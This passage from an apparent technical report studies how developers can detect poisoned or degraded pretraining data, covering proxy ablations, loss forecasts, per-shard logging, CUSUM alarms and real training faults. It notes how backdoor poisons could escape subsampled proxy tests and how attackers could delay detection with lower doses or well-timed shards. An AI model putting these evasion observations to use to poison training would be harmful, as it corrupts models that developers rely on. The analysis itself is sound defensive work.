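which is 0.05 here. A very small learning rate makes the second-order term negligible, and the ranking then depends only on the dot products.

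Real training has thousands of steps, so the team also tested the explanation directly by adding up the dot products over the first 2,000 steps of the proxy and large-model runs. At small learning rates, the totals ranked the recipes almost identically at both sizes, with a correlation above 0.98. At higher rates, the proxy's dot products still correlated with the tuned large models' results at about 0.88, while the correlation for the proxy's loss fell below 0.4.

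Using a tiny learning rate also saves compute. The ranking varied less between seeds, and in one experiment a proxy reached a correlation above 0.95 after about 27% of its planned steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers may not need repeated runs at such low learning rates. That advice suits recipes whose losses differ by tenths of a nat, but applying it to a difference of 0.01 nats requires measuring the noise first.

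The remedy may also hide some kinds of poisoning. A model trained at a tiny learning rate learns little beyond the broad patterns of text, and fluent prose with false claims or code with subtle bugs shares most of those patterns with good text. The gradients from the poisoned text and the good text would therefore point in nearly the same direction.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* measures training time as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and in its theory the poison's influence builds up as training continues. A proxy trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁴ covers only 1/300 of that time in the same number of steps, so if the theory is right, the run would end long before slow damage appeared. A developer could run the ablation at both a tiny learning rate and the usual one, and investigate the shard if either run shows harm.

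### From whole datasets to one bad shard

None of these three studies tested poisoned data, and most of their recipes differ from one another by far more than a 1% bad shard. The blends of Dolma and DCLM change in steps of 25%, and the blends of high-rated and low-rated text in steps of 10%. Some recipes are closer to a shard ablation because they drop a single source, such as the European Parliament proceedings in the Pile. However, the headline figures pool all pairs of recipes, so they don't show how often the proxy was right about the most similar ones.

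A high correlation across very different recipes can coexist with errors larger than the harm from a bad shard. Suppose that the losses of a set of recipes have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats at full size, and that their correlation with the proxy's losses is 0.95. A prediction of one recipe's full-size loss from its proxy still has a typical error of

0.1 × √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.031 nats

which is more than three times the harm from 5% random tokens. Two mixtures that share 99% of their text probably have similar errors, so most of the error should cancel when the developer subtracts one loss from the other. An experiment with deliberately spoiled shards at several model sizes would show how much remains.

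A shard that contains both useful and harmful text can even help a small model and hurt a large one, because a small run benefits more from extra text. According to the printed Chinchilla coefficients, 5% more tokens lower the loss by about 0.009 nats in a run of 10 billion tokens, but by only about 0.002 in a run of 1.4 trillion tokens. Suppose a shard adds 5% more tokens, but its bad documents raise the loss by 0.004 nats at both sizes. The shard then lowers the small model's loss by about 0.005 nats overall and raises the large model's by about 0.002. A developer who compared small proxy runs with and without the extra text would accept the shard.

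Sampling causes a different problem when the harm depends on the number of bad documents instead of their share. Suppose an attacker hides 250 poisoned documents, enough for a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, in a shard of 100 billion tokens. A random sample of 2 billion tokens from the shard would contain about five of them, probably too few to plant the backdoor in a proxy trained on it. The shard could then pass the proxy test even if the tester knew the trigger and tried it. To test for this kind of attack, a developer would have to train the proxy on the whole shard, which might be more text than a small model normally trains on.

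The gap in scale is also much wider in practice than in these experiments, whose large models had at most about 1 billion parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes more than 800 times the compute of the largest model in *DataDecide*, and about 43,000 times that of its 150-million-parameter models. Khaddaj's proxies were already less reliable on some tests at a 370-fold gap.

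### When the harm curves cross

Even if a proxy correctly finds that a shard is harmful, it may misjudge how harmful. Both C and a in the harm law Cε^a from *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* grow with model size, so the curves for a small and a large model cross where

ε = (C_small / C_large)^(1/(a_large − a_small))

Suppose C = 1 and a = 1.0 for the small model, and C = 2 and a = 1.3 for the large one. With these values, which are illustrative and not measured, the curves cross at a poison rate of (1/2)^(1/0.3), or about 10%.

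| Poison rate | Perplexity rise, small model | Perplexity rise, large model | Large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.025% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.50% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 30% | 42% | 1.4 |

At rates below the crossing, a shard that makes up 1% of the mixture would look twice as harmful in the proxy as it would be in the real run. That error might lead a developer to reject an acceptable shard, but it wouldn't hide a bad one.

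The result is different when the developer raises the dose to make the harm visible. In a proxy run with 30% bad text, the measured harm is 30%, but the harm to the large model would be 42% at that dose. The developer might then divide the measured 30% by 30 to estimate the harm at a 1% dose. The resulting 1% is right for the small model but twice the large model's true harm at that dose.

Dividing the harm by 30 works for the small model only because its exponent is exactly 1 in this example. In the real experiments, the smaller models' exponents fell below 1 as training went on. With an exponent of 0.5, cutting the dose thirtyfold cuts the harm only about 5.5 times, so dividing by 30 would underestimate the harm to the small model more than fivefold. Whether that estimate is too low for the large model depends on the large model's C and a.

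The crossing point is very sensitive to the exponents. If the large model's exponent were 1.2 instead of 1.3, the curves would cross at about 3%, and if it were 1.1, at about 0.1%. With an exponent of 1.1, the proxy would underestimate the harm at nearly every rate a developer is likely to test. Developers therefore can't assume that a proxy overestimates the harm at a rate of 1%.

The curves may also bend at very low rates, because the theory predicts that the exponent drops when the rate is below a threshold that depends on the amount of data per parameter. If this happened to a large model, low rates would harm it more than its curve at higher rates suggests. A proxy trained on about as many tokens per parameter as the large run is more likely, though not certain, to show the drop at a similar rate. To match the 70-billion-parameter model's tokens per parameter, a 100-million-parameter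 proxy would need 2 billion tokens.

A developer can estimate the trend by repeating the ablation at several model sizes and doses. Testing three sizes and four doses with three seeds each would require 36 runs, plus nine clean runs for comparison. With the 150-million, 300-million and 530-million-parameter configurations from *DataDecide*, the 45 runs would take about five times the compute of one of that paper's largest models, or less than 1% of the compute for the 70-billion-parameter run.

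The fitted values of C and a would show where the curves cross among the proxies. Extending the trend to a model 100 times larger is still a guess, and the eight scaling-law methods did not improve on single-size rankings, which suggests caution. Run-to-run noise will also hide the effects of the lowest doses, so the fit will depend mainly on doses well above those the developer expects in the real mixture.

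## What can the large run's own curves reveal?

The large run's loss curves can reveal bad data that arrives in one stretch of training, because the clean held-out loss bends there. Bad data that makes up the same share of every batch raises the whole curve without bending it, which a developer can see only by comparing the curve with a forecast. The most accurate forecasts that teams have published in advance came within 0.2% to 1% of the final loss, or roughly 0.005 to 0.02 nats.

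### Forecasting the loss from a ladder of smaller runs

The developer first trains a series of models, called a scaling ladder. Each model uses several times the compute of the one before, and all of them use the same recipe and data mixture. The developer measures every model's final loss on the same text and fits the formula

L(C) = A/C^α + E

where C is the compute, counted in arithmetic operations. A and α describe how the loss falls as compute grows, and E is the loss that would remain however large the run became. This is the Chinchilla law reduced to one variable, which works if every model in the ladder divides its compute between parameters and tokens by the same rule.

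For example, three runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute might end at losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.40. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.40 and the next by 0.20, so the gain halves each time. Further gains of 0.10, 0.05, 0.025 and so on add up to 0.20, which makes E = 2.20. The other constants are A = 0.80 and α = 0.30, so the formula gives a loss of 2.25 for a run with 10,000 units.

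Leaving out E makes the forecast too low. A straight line through the logarithms of the same three points gives a loss of 1.90 at 10,000 units, so a healthy run's loss would look 0.35 nats too high. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an interactive page of scaling fits, reports that the two-constant version also predicts too low a loss at very large compute.

Extrapolation also magnifies small errors. If the middle run in the example had scored 2.61 nats instead of 2.60, the forecast at 10,000 units would drop by 0.024 nats, from 2.25 to about 2.23. A real ladder has more runs, so each one matters less, but the forecast still depends mostly on the largest ones. On the interactive page, the forecasts get worse when a reader removes the largest run from the fit.

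The points fall on a smooth curve only if the training settings suit each model size. *nanoLM* (2023) found that the power law fitted badly when the settings did not follow a rule for transferring them between widths. With the rule, a fit to runs of 38 million to 1.7 billion parameters predicted the loss of a 26-billion-parameter model after 7,000 steps. The constant E was 3.37 in that fit and 2.82 in another, for a 52-billion-parameter model after 10,000 steps. E therefore depends on the training recipe, and a developer can't reuse a value fitted to someone else's runs.

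### How close the forecasts have come

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the method widely known. OpenAI fitted the formula to smaller models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training set. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and reported that it was highly accurate. Outsiders learned of the forecast only after the run had finished.

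Marin, an open project run by the non-profit Open Athena, publishes its forecasts before it knows the results. Its Delphi suite consists of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. The largest has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the models, reports that a published forecast came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. To keep the sizes comparable, the recipe lowers the learning rate for longer runs. Its formula gives a 600-billion-token run about a fifth of the rate of a 2.5-billion-token run.

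Marin's next forecasts covered mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. The run reached a lower loss than forecast. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that this run and a later one with 67 billion parameters both landed within 1% of their targets.

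Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. It finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of the model's score on Paloma, based on runs 300 times smaller. A couple of weeks into training, Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the run was matching the predictions.

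These cases come from teams that worked hard to make their runs predictable. Companies whose forecasts were wrong have little reason to publish them, so the typical error across the industry may well be larger.

### Bad data in one stretch and bad data throughout

When a bad shard enters partway through a run, the clean held-out loss falls more slowly than usual, and may flatten or rise, until the shard has passed. The training loss changes sooner because it includes the bad text. The developer can compare the curve before and after the shard without a forecast, and can confirm the shard's role with a fork test, which restarts the run from a checkpoint in two copies that differ only in that shard.

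Bad data mixed evenly through the run affects every checkpoint, so there is no healthy period to compare with. The table shows how much higher the loss of two degraded runs would be than that of a clean run, using the printed Chinchilla coefficients for a model that trains on 1.4 trillion tokens. Both degraded runs contain 100 billion useless tokens, about 7% of the total. In one run they fill the stretch from 700 to 800 billion tokens, and in the other they are mixed evenly with good text.

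| Tokens trained on | Gap if junk fills one stretch (nats) | Gap if junk is evenly mixed (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 billion | 0 | 0.0065 |
| 700 billion | 0 | 0.0042 |
| 800 billion | 0.0073 | 0.0040 |
| 1.4 trillion | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |

Both runs end 0.0034 nats above the clean one, since both lost the same amount of good text. The concentrated junk flattens the curve at 800 billion tokens, where the loss should have fallen by 0.0073. The evenly mixed junk produces a smooth curve whose gap from the clean run slowly shrinks. These figures are approximate because the law describes the final losses of separate runs, and a single run also changes its learning rate during training. Text that teaches the model something wrong could make the gap grow instead.

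Planned changes bend the curve too. Dial's chart of the 535-billion-parameter run marks five: two updates to the data mixture, two increases in the length of text the model reads at once, and a change in how the machines exchange data. Someone could time a bad shard to coincide with such a change. Teams also make changes they hadn't planned. According to its retrospective, Marin added new datasets late in the run of its earlier 8-billion-parameter model, between 11.1 and 12.75 trillion tokens, in response to shifting timelines and data availability. A forecast made at the start of that run could not have allowed for them.

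### How forecast error limits detection

If a run with evenly mixed bad data ends with a higher loss than forecast, the gap is the harm from the data plus the forecast's error. A developer can't separate the two from the final loss alone, so they can't reliably detect harm smaller than the forecast's usual error.

The next table converts the errors Marin reported into two measures of harm, the share of random tokens and the share of lost data, assuming a final loss of 2.25 nats. The share of random tokens is based on Subramanyam and colleagues' experiments with 10 billion training tokens. The share of lost data is for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and its range comes from using both the printed and refitted versions of the Chinchilla law.

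| Forecast error | Error in nats | Random tokens that do equal harm | Equivalent loss of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.0045 | about 2.5% | 9% to 22% |
| 1% | 0.0225 | about 9% | 37% to 64% |

A forecast accurate to within 1% is excellent for planning a run but weak for detecting bad data, since a model could lose the equivalent of a third of its training text and still finish within that margin.

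A run can match its forecast even if some of its data is degraded. The 129-billion-parameter run finished below its forecast loss of 2.252. If degraded data had raised its final loss by exactly that margin, the forecast would have looked exact. Improvements made during a run can hide the effect of bad data in the same way. Open Athena described its Paloma forecast as a lower bound on performance because it planned to keep improving the model during training.

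The ladder's small models can also be trained on the same bad data as the large run. If 5% of the mixture is junk at every size, the small models' losses are higher too, and the fitted curve passes through those higher losses. The large run then matches its forecast unless the harm grows or shrinks with size in a way the formula doesn't capture. To prevent this, the developer has to train the ladder on data that has passed stricter checks than the full mixture. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes two smaller models as steps that validated the data pipeline, architecture and training recipe for the largest one. Such steps can expose a broken pipeline, but a fault that affects all the sizes equally would look normal.

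A forecast based on the run's own beginning has the same weakness. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave forecasters the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, along with the run's settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. On smooth loss curves, the best language model's error was about a third of the error from repeating the last value. A curve-fitting program given only the numbers did almost as well. But if bad data is present from the first step, both would extend the damaged curve without detecting a problem.

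Zhao and colleagues also included runs that eventually failed, and no method reliably distinguished them from healthy runs in advance. Information about related runs reduced the error on loss curves by 39%, more than anything else they tried. A developer's records of earlier runs with trusted data may therefore be more useful than a more sophisticated forecasting method.

One possible way around the forecast's error is to compare two losses from the same model. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) studied how models' loss on test text relates to their loss on text like their training data. Changing the pretraining data affected this relationship most, while changing the architecture, tokeniser, model size, context length or optimiser settings had little or no effect. A developer could plot clean held-out loss against validation loss for a small, trusted run and check whether the large run's checkpoints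 fall on the same line. This requires no forecast across compute because the line barely depends on model size.

Nobody has shown that this comparison works for a mixture with 1% bad text, where the effect should be much smaller than that of swapping a whole dataset. Ordinary changes to the mixture would also move the line. Still, a careful developer already has the numbers for the comparison.

Earlier models are a poorer standard for comparison. In late 2026 OpenAI published the held-out perplexity of its base models, the versions before later training stages. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being nearly three years apart. OpenAI had changed its tokeniser in between, and it acknowledges that the held-out data is small. Similar scores across generations are therefore weak evidence about whether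 the newer model's data was bad.

### What to log during the run

Loss on clean held-out data, measured by domain at every checkpoint, is the most direct measure of the harm from degraded data. Its main weakness is that the developer gets a new reading only when someone runs the evaluation.

Training loss is available at every step, but its average over the whole batch can mislead. If code has a loss of 1.2 nats, web text has a loss of 2.5, and code makes up 20% of the mixture, the average is 2.24. Raising the share of code to 30% lowers the average to 2.11, even though the model has not improved on either. In Dial, the 67-billion-parameter model trained on more code than the 129-billion-parameter one, so their training losses are not directly comparable.

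To avoid this confusion, the developer can label each document with its source and shard and have the training software average the loss separately for each label. In a run that uses each document once, the software computes the loss on each document before the model trains on it, so the training loss for a source measures how well the model predicts new text from that source.

The loss on each data source can be measured precisely, even for a small source. Each step of Marin's 535-billion-parameter run used 46.1 million tokens, so a source with a 1% share would supply 461,000 of them. By the same calculation as for held-out text, the error in that source's loss would be about 0.004 nats at a single step. Correlation between tokens makes the real error larger, but averaging over a hundred steps would easily make up for that.

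Random tokens keep a source's loss far above that of similar sources, while repetitive spam and copies of earlier shards push it below. Training loss by source misses fluent text with false content, such as the output of Poison Fountain. An insider can also hide bad text by mixing it into a large, trusted source, so logging by shard is safer than logging by source alone.

Gradient size, the length of the vector that the optimiser uses to update the parameters, measures how strongly each batch pushes the model to change. A shard that conflicts with what the model has learned could produce much larger gradients than usual, even if the average loss hardly changes. Gradient size helps to explain a jump in the loss, as the next part shows. Arcee AI, which developed Trinity, also records the maximum and average of the model's logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, as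 an early warning of instability.

Capability evaluations can show harm that does not appear in the loss, such as code that looks right but fails when run. They are also noisier than the loss. A score of 50% on a 1,000-question benchmark has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point drop is weak evidence of harm.

Task scores also need their own forecast. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that standard power laws for loss can't accurately model performance on individual tasks. Their method uses a ladder to predict a task's loss from model and data size, then predicts the task score from that loss. Marin does something similar for the Delphi models. Below about 10²¹ operations, the Delphi models' accuracy and other scores that count only correct answers stay near chance, even while the underlying probabilities improve. A ladder of only small models would therefore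 have no accuracy trend to extend.

### Loss spikes and other false alarms

A loss spike is a sudden jump in training loss, usually followed by a recovery. Bad data can cause one, but so can the optimiser, the arithmetic or the architecture, so a developer who treats every spike as a sign of poisoning will waste a lot of time.

Dial describes a test in which the data stayed the same and only the learning rate changed. The team trained a small model and measured the gradient of its embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors. At the standard learning rate for that table, the largest gradient spike was about 6 times the median. It was about 60 times the median at a rate 1.2 times higher, and about 700 times at a rate 1.4 times higher. The spikes also grew during training. Exempting the table from one of the optimiser's constraints solved the problem.

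The team found a different arithmetic fault. In one run out of ten, at about one step in 10,000, a calculation split across several GPUs gave the wrong answer, and the size of the model's output layer collapsed. A sudden fault that appears at random times in a few runs would look suspicious to anyone already worried about sabotage.

Experienced engineers don't always agree about how serious loss spikes are. Marin's retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model says training behaved as expected for about 70,000 steps but had many more spikes than the 8-billion-parameter run. Some outsiders told the team the model was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. According to Hall, the run finished after "much surgery", most notably a change that normalises vectors inside the attention mechanism, and the model turned out well.

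Newer recipes can avoid spikes altogether, so any that still occur are more informative. Dial reports none in the 129-billion and 67-billion-parameter runs. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes a model with 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, that trained on 10 trillion tokens without a spike. Its developers extrapolated the learning rate from runs that took about a hundredth of the compute.

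When the training loss spikes, the developer can measure that batch's loss with a checkpoint saved just before the spike. If the loss is unusually high there too, the text is worth inspecting. If it isn't, the cause is more likely in the optimiser or the hardware. Harm from data should still show in the clean held-out loss after the training loss has recovered, so an automatic alarm should use several evaluations and not react to a single high reading.

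### An alarm that adds up small rises

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method from industrial quality control that detects small, lasting changes in a noisy measurement. To apply it to held-out loss, the developer needs an expected value for each checkpoint and the standard deviation σ of the usual scatter around it. The reading x is the observed loss minus the expected loss, divided by σ. Starting from S = 0, the developer updates the sum after each evaluation:

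S = max(0, S + x − k)

In a healthy run, x averages zero, so subtracting k pulls S back down to zero. If the loss rises and stays high, S climbs, and the alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h.

The usual choice for k is half the shift that the developer wants to detect, according to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides. With normally distributed readings, the logarithm of the evidence ratio between a shift of δ and no shift is

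δx − δ²/2 = δ × (x − δ/2)

so with k = δ/2 each update adds to S in proportion to the evidence that the reading supplies. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5. At S = 5, the readings since the sum last stood at zero are e⁵, or about 150, times as likely with the shift as without it.

Suppose the loss has risen by about one standard deviation and the next ten readings are 1.2, 0.4, 1.9, 0.6, 1.4, −0.3, 1.7, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.6. The running sum is then 0.7, 0.6, 2.0, 2.1, 3.0, 2.2, 3.4, 4.0, 4.4 and 5.5, which triggers the alarm at the tenth evaluation, although no single reading reached two standard deviations. A rule that requires one reading above three standard deviations would take 44 evaluations on average to detect the same shift.

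The average number of evaluations before an alarm is called the average run length. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives it as

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

where Δ is the true shift minus k, and b = h + 1.166. If Δ is zero, the formula becomes b². For k = 0.5 and h = 5, the results are:

| True shift in σ | Average evaluations before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | about 940 |
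| 0.25 | about 140 |
| 0.5 | 38 |
| 1 | about 10 |
| 2 | about 4 |

SAS, a statistical software company, lists the standard tables of these values, including one in Douglas Montgomery's textbook on quality control. Montgomery gives 10.4 evaluations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, close to the formula's 10.3. He gives 465 evaluations between false alarms because his chart tests for falls as well as rises, which halves the interval.

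The time between false alarms varies widely around its average. In a simulation by SigmaXL, another software company, a chart was designed to give a false alarm every 370 readings on average, but the median was 255, so half the false alarms came sooner than that.

Scoring each domain separately multiplies the number of false alarms. An evaluation every 1,000 steps would give about 390 readings over Marin's 535-billion-parameter run. With a separate cumulative sum for each of Paloma's 546 domains, the developer would expect about 230 false alarms in a healthy run. Raising the alarm threshold h to 8 cuts this to about 11, but detecting a real shift of one standard deviation then takes an average of 16 evaluations instead of 10.

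The formula assumes that the readings are independent. Knoth's software for calculating run lengths (*Statistical Process Control*, 2024) likewise covers normally distributed, independent data. Readings from one training run are not independent, because neighbouring checkpoints share most of what they have learned. If one checkpoint happens to be slightly worse than expected, the next one probably is too, and the sum counts the same chance deviation twice.

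If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, the variance of a long sum is three times larger than if the readings were independent. By a rough calculation, a false alarm would occur about every 30 evaluations instead of every 940. Raising the alarm threshold h to about 14 restores the original rate, but detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes about 25 evaluations. Evaluating the model more often doesn't help much, since checkpoints closer together are more strongly correlated. The developer can measure the correlation in earlier clean runs and set h by simulation.

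The kind of bad data the alarm can catch depends on how the developer sets the expected loss. If the developer uses the loss forecast and it is one standard deviation too low, the alarm will go off after about ten evaluations even in a healthy run. A curve fitted to the run's own earlier checkpoints avoids that error and suits a bad shard that arrives partway through, but it hides any harm present since the first step. The curve has to stay fixed once the suspect shard enters the run, because refitting it at every checkpoint would gradually build the damage into the expected loss.

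## How long could degradation go unnoticed?

Bad training data could go unnoticed for a few days, for the whole run, or for good. With daily evaluations on a clean held-out set, a cumulative-sum alarm takes about ten days to go off after a bad shard suddenly raises the loss by one standard deviation of its usual scatter. If bad data does a constant amount of harm from the first day, and that harm is smaller than the error of the loss forecast, the run will probably finish without an alarm.

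Those figures come from a simple model. The closest evidence from real runs is a handful of accidental faults that training teams have reported themselves. The teams took between about a week and almost the whole run to notice them.

### Accidental faults in real runs

An appendix to *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes three troubled training runs. Marin published retrospectives on its models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and in April 2025 OpenAI staff publicly discussed training GPT-4.5. All the faults in the table appear to have been accidents.

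| Run | What was wrong | When it began | What exposed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT, first attempt | Training text in date order (suspected) | First step | Flat training and validation loss | About a week |
| BloombergGPT, second attempt | Weight decay on the wrong parameters | First step | A search for the cause of another problem | More than 4.5 days |
| BloombergGPT, final run | Never explained | About day 42 | Flat validation loss | About a week |
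| Marin 8B | Outdated settings for token positions | First step | Not stated | About 2.7 trillion tokens, 21% of the run |
| Marin 32B | Poor shuffling | First step | Shift in training loss | About 190,000 of 192,000 steps |
| Marin 32B | Test questions in the training text | Step 160,000 | Final benchmark | Up to 32,000 steps, the rest of the run |
| GPT-4.5 | Bug in a software library | Not stated | Rare crashes | Not stated |

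In Bloomberg's first attempt, the team sorted the financial text by month, starting in 2007, so that newer facts would override older ones. The validation text came from 2022, so the team expected validation loss to be much higher than training loss at first, and the gap to shrink as the training text became more recent. When both losses went flat, the team couldn't tell whether something was broken or the losses would recover on their own. It abandoned the date order because waiting would have meant training for many more steps without a usable warning signal. It never established whether the order had caused the problem.

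The second attempt used shuffled data. After about 4.5 days the gradients began to grow, and four modified restarts failed to stop this. While inspecting the model's parameters, the team found that the software was applying weight decay, a steady pull towards zero, to a set of scaling factors that should stay near one. The team believes this practice came from the code for BERT, an older language model. The bug did not explain the growing gradients, but the team might not have found it without them.

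Bloomberg's final run went smoothly for about 42 days. Around day 48, the team noticed that the validation loss had not improved for a week. Perplexity on the validation text, all from July 2022, had risen from 8.30 to 8.35, a loss increase of 0.006 nats. The team then built a second validation set from unused text of the same period as the training data. Perplexity on that set had fallen from 8.43 to 8.38 over the same week, a loss decrease of 0.006 nats. A developer with only the second set would have seen no sign of a problem. The team restarted from seven days earlier, reshuffled the remaining data and tried lower learning rates, among other changes, but the validation loss flattened every time. It stopped training after using 77% of the data.

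A shuffling fault in Marin's 32-billion-parameter run lasted almost to the end. The software ordered the blocks of text with the formula (a × x + b) mod N, where x is a block's place in the reading order, N is the number of blocks, and a and b are constants. With ten blocks, a = 3 and b = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. With a = 1, the blocks arrive in their original order, so similar documents stay together. The team used the formula because it needs no stored list, but it mixes the text badly when a is very small or very large.

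Near step 190,000, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the validation loss showed no matching shift. Such a shift normally follows a change in the data mixture, but the team had not changed the mixture. They had already begun to suspect the shuffle and took the shift as further evidence. They then retrained the last 32,000 steps with a better shuffle and cleaner mathematical text. All validation losses improved, so the original validation curve had looked normal even though the loss was higher than necessary. Because the team changed both the shuffle and the data at once, it is unclear how much each contributed.

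The training data for the last 32,000 steps also included questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems. The team had changed its preprocessing to drop the file with the test questions, but the computing cluster still held an older copy. A developer who removes a poisoned shard from the source list could make the same mistake and keep training on a cached copy.

The leaked questions lowered the model's score. The standard version of the test marks each calculation with special tags, but the leaked version did not. Because the model had seen the questions without tags, it assigned very low probability to the tagged version and scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model. It did much better with a differently formatted prompt, and this inconsistency led the team to investigate.

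Marin's 8-billion-parameter model initially encoded token positions with settings from Llama 2, an older open model. The team switched to the Llama 3 settings around the time it moved the run to new hardware, and Marin's retrospective mentions no warning from the loss curves. The retrospective also describes a monitoring mistake. The team meant to evaluate a running average of the model's parameters, which usually scores better than the latest version, but computed the average the wrong way round, and for a while the average scored almost the same as the ordinary model.

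OpenAI's staff saw a recurring crash but underrated its cause. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes their description of the crash, which happened once in every 100 or 1,000 steps and was "very easy to dismiss". According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes with quotations from the discussion, the cause that got the fewest votes from the team was the right one. It was a simple summation in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, that failed only on an unusual path through the code. Fixing it removed several faults that had seemed unrelated.

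Very bad data can cause visible problems much sooner. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, by the developers of the open 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, describes earlier trials with 104 billion parameters that broke down soon after they started. The team blamed a low-precision number format and data containing a lot of garbage. For the full model, it changed the format, cleaned the data and added a normalisation layer. Training then went almost perfectly, but how much the garbage contributed to the earlier failures remains unknown.

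These cases make detection look faster than it is, because teams can only report the faults they found. Suppose a certain kind of fault has a 1% chance of discovery each day, so the average wait is 100 days. In 90-day runs, teams would find about 60% of these faults, after an average of 38 days. The average delay in published cases would then be 38 days, which would leave out the other 40% of faults. Openly documented projects may also differ from secretive ones, whose faults rarely become public even when staff find them.

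### A simple model of the delay

The time to detection depends mainly on the number of days between evaluations (m), how much the data raises the clean held-out loss (δ), and the standard deviation of the readings around the expected curve (σ).

As before, the alarm goes off when the logarithm of the evidence ratio reaches 5. For a shift of δ, each reading adds (δ/σ)²/2 to that logarithm on average, so the time in days is

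t ≈ 10 × m × (σ/δ)²

The values in the table come from the formula with σ = 0.003 nats, assuming that the developer has tuned the alarm to the size of the shift and that the readings are independent.

| Rise in clean loss (nats) | Rise in σ | Daily evaluation | Weekly evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 2 | about 3 days | about 3 weeks |
| 0.003 | 1 | about 10 days | about 10 weeks |
| 0.0015 | 0.5 | about 40 days | about 40 weeks |
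| 0.00075 | 0.25 | about 160 days | about 160 weeks |

Halving the harm quadruples the delay before detection, so an attacker can stay hidden much longer by using slightly less poison. If the harm is proportional to ε^a, where ε is the poison rate, the delay is proportional to ε^(−2a). Halving the poison rate then multiplies the delay by 4 if a = 1, by 8 if a = 1.5 and by 16 if a = 2.

Correlated readings lengthen these delays, to about 25 days instead of ten for a shift of one standard deviation in the earlier alarm example.

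The formula also assumes that the harm appears all at once, whereas the harm from a real shard builds up as the model trains on it. In a 90-day run of 1.4 trillion tokens, the model trains on 15.6 billion tokens a day, so a shard of 100 billion useless tokens takes 6.4 days. If that shard starts halfway through the run, the loss is 0.0073 nats too high by the end of the shard, according to the earlier estimate from the Chinchilla law. The gap therefore grows by about 0.0011 nats, or 0.38σ, each day.

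With an allowance k of 0.5, and if each reading equals its average, the alarm's running sum on the first six days is 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1.9, 3.3 and 5.1. It crosses the threshold of 5 on the sixth day, when the model has read more than nine-tenths of the shard. This alarm would almost certainly miss a shard of 10 billion tokens, because the model would finish reading it in less than a day and the loss would rise by only about a quarter of σ.

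After the alarm goes off, a developer still has to decide whether to believe it. An OpenAI speaker whom Lockwood quotes estimated that about half of the signs that looked really bad during training turned out to be fine. A careful developer should expect a similar rate of false alarms here. If they think one shard in 100 does harm of this size, they start with odds of 99 to 1 against the shard being bad. An evidence ratio of 150 changes those odds to about 3 to 2 in favour, so the chance that the shard is bad is about 60%.

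Investigating a false alarm takes time too. During the 8-billion-parameter run, the Marin team lengthened the periods in which it temporarily lowered the learning rate. Loss fell on web text and Wikipedia as expected but jumped on several sets of forum and Twitter posts. Later analysis traced the jump to spaces at the ends of the held-out texts. The training texts had no such spaces, and the longer periods of low learning rate had made the model assign them an even lower probability.

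### The same harm in a 90-day run

In this example, the developer evaluates a 90-day run daily, and the readings have a σ of 0.003 nats. In two versions of the run, bad data raises the clean loss by 0.003 nats, or 1σ. The developer's forecast is as accurate as Marin's best, so for a final loss of 2.25 nats it is wrong by up to 0.0045 nats, or 1.5σ.

In the first version, a bad source joins the mixture on day 30 and stays there. From then on, the readings are on average one standard deviation above the curve the developer fitted to the first 29 days. The alarm goes off around day 40, though by chance it could go off as early as day 35 or later than day 50. If the staff take three days to check the alarm and decide what to do, they stop the run on day 43 and go back to the checkpoint from day 30, losing 13 days of training.

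In the second version, the bad data makes up the same share of the mixture from day 1, so the developer has to rely on the forecast. The readings are 1σ above the forecast on average, but a healthy run could be 1.5σ above it because it was too low. To avoid false alarms, the developer must raise the allowance k from 0.5 to 2.0.

With that setting, a healthy run whose forecast is too low by the full 1.5σ gives a false alarm only about once in 940 evaluations. If the forecast is right, the degraded run would trigger the alarm less than once in 100,000 evaluations, so it almost certainly reaches day 90 unnoticed. Its final loss is 0.13% above the forecast, so the developer would probably consider the run a success.

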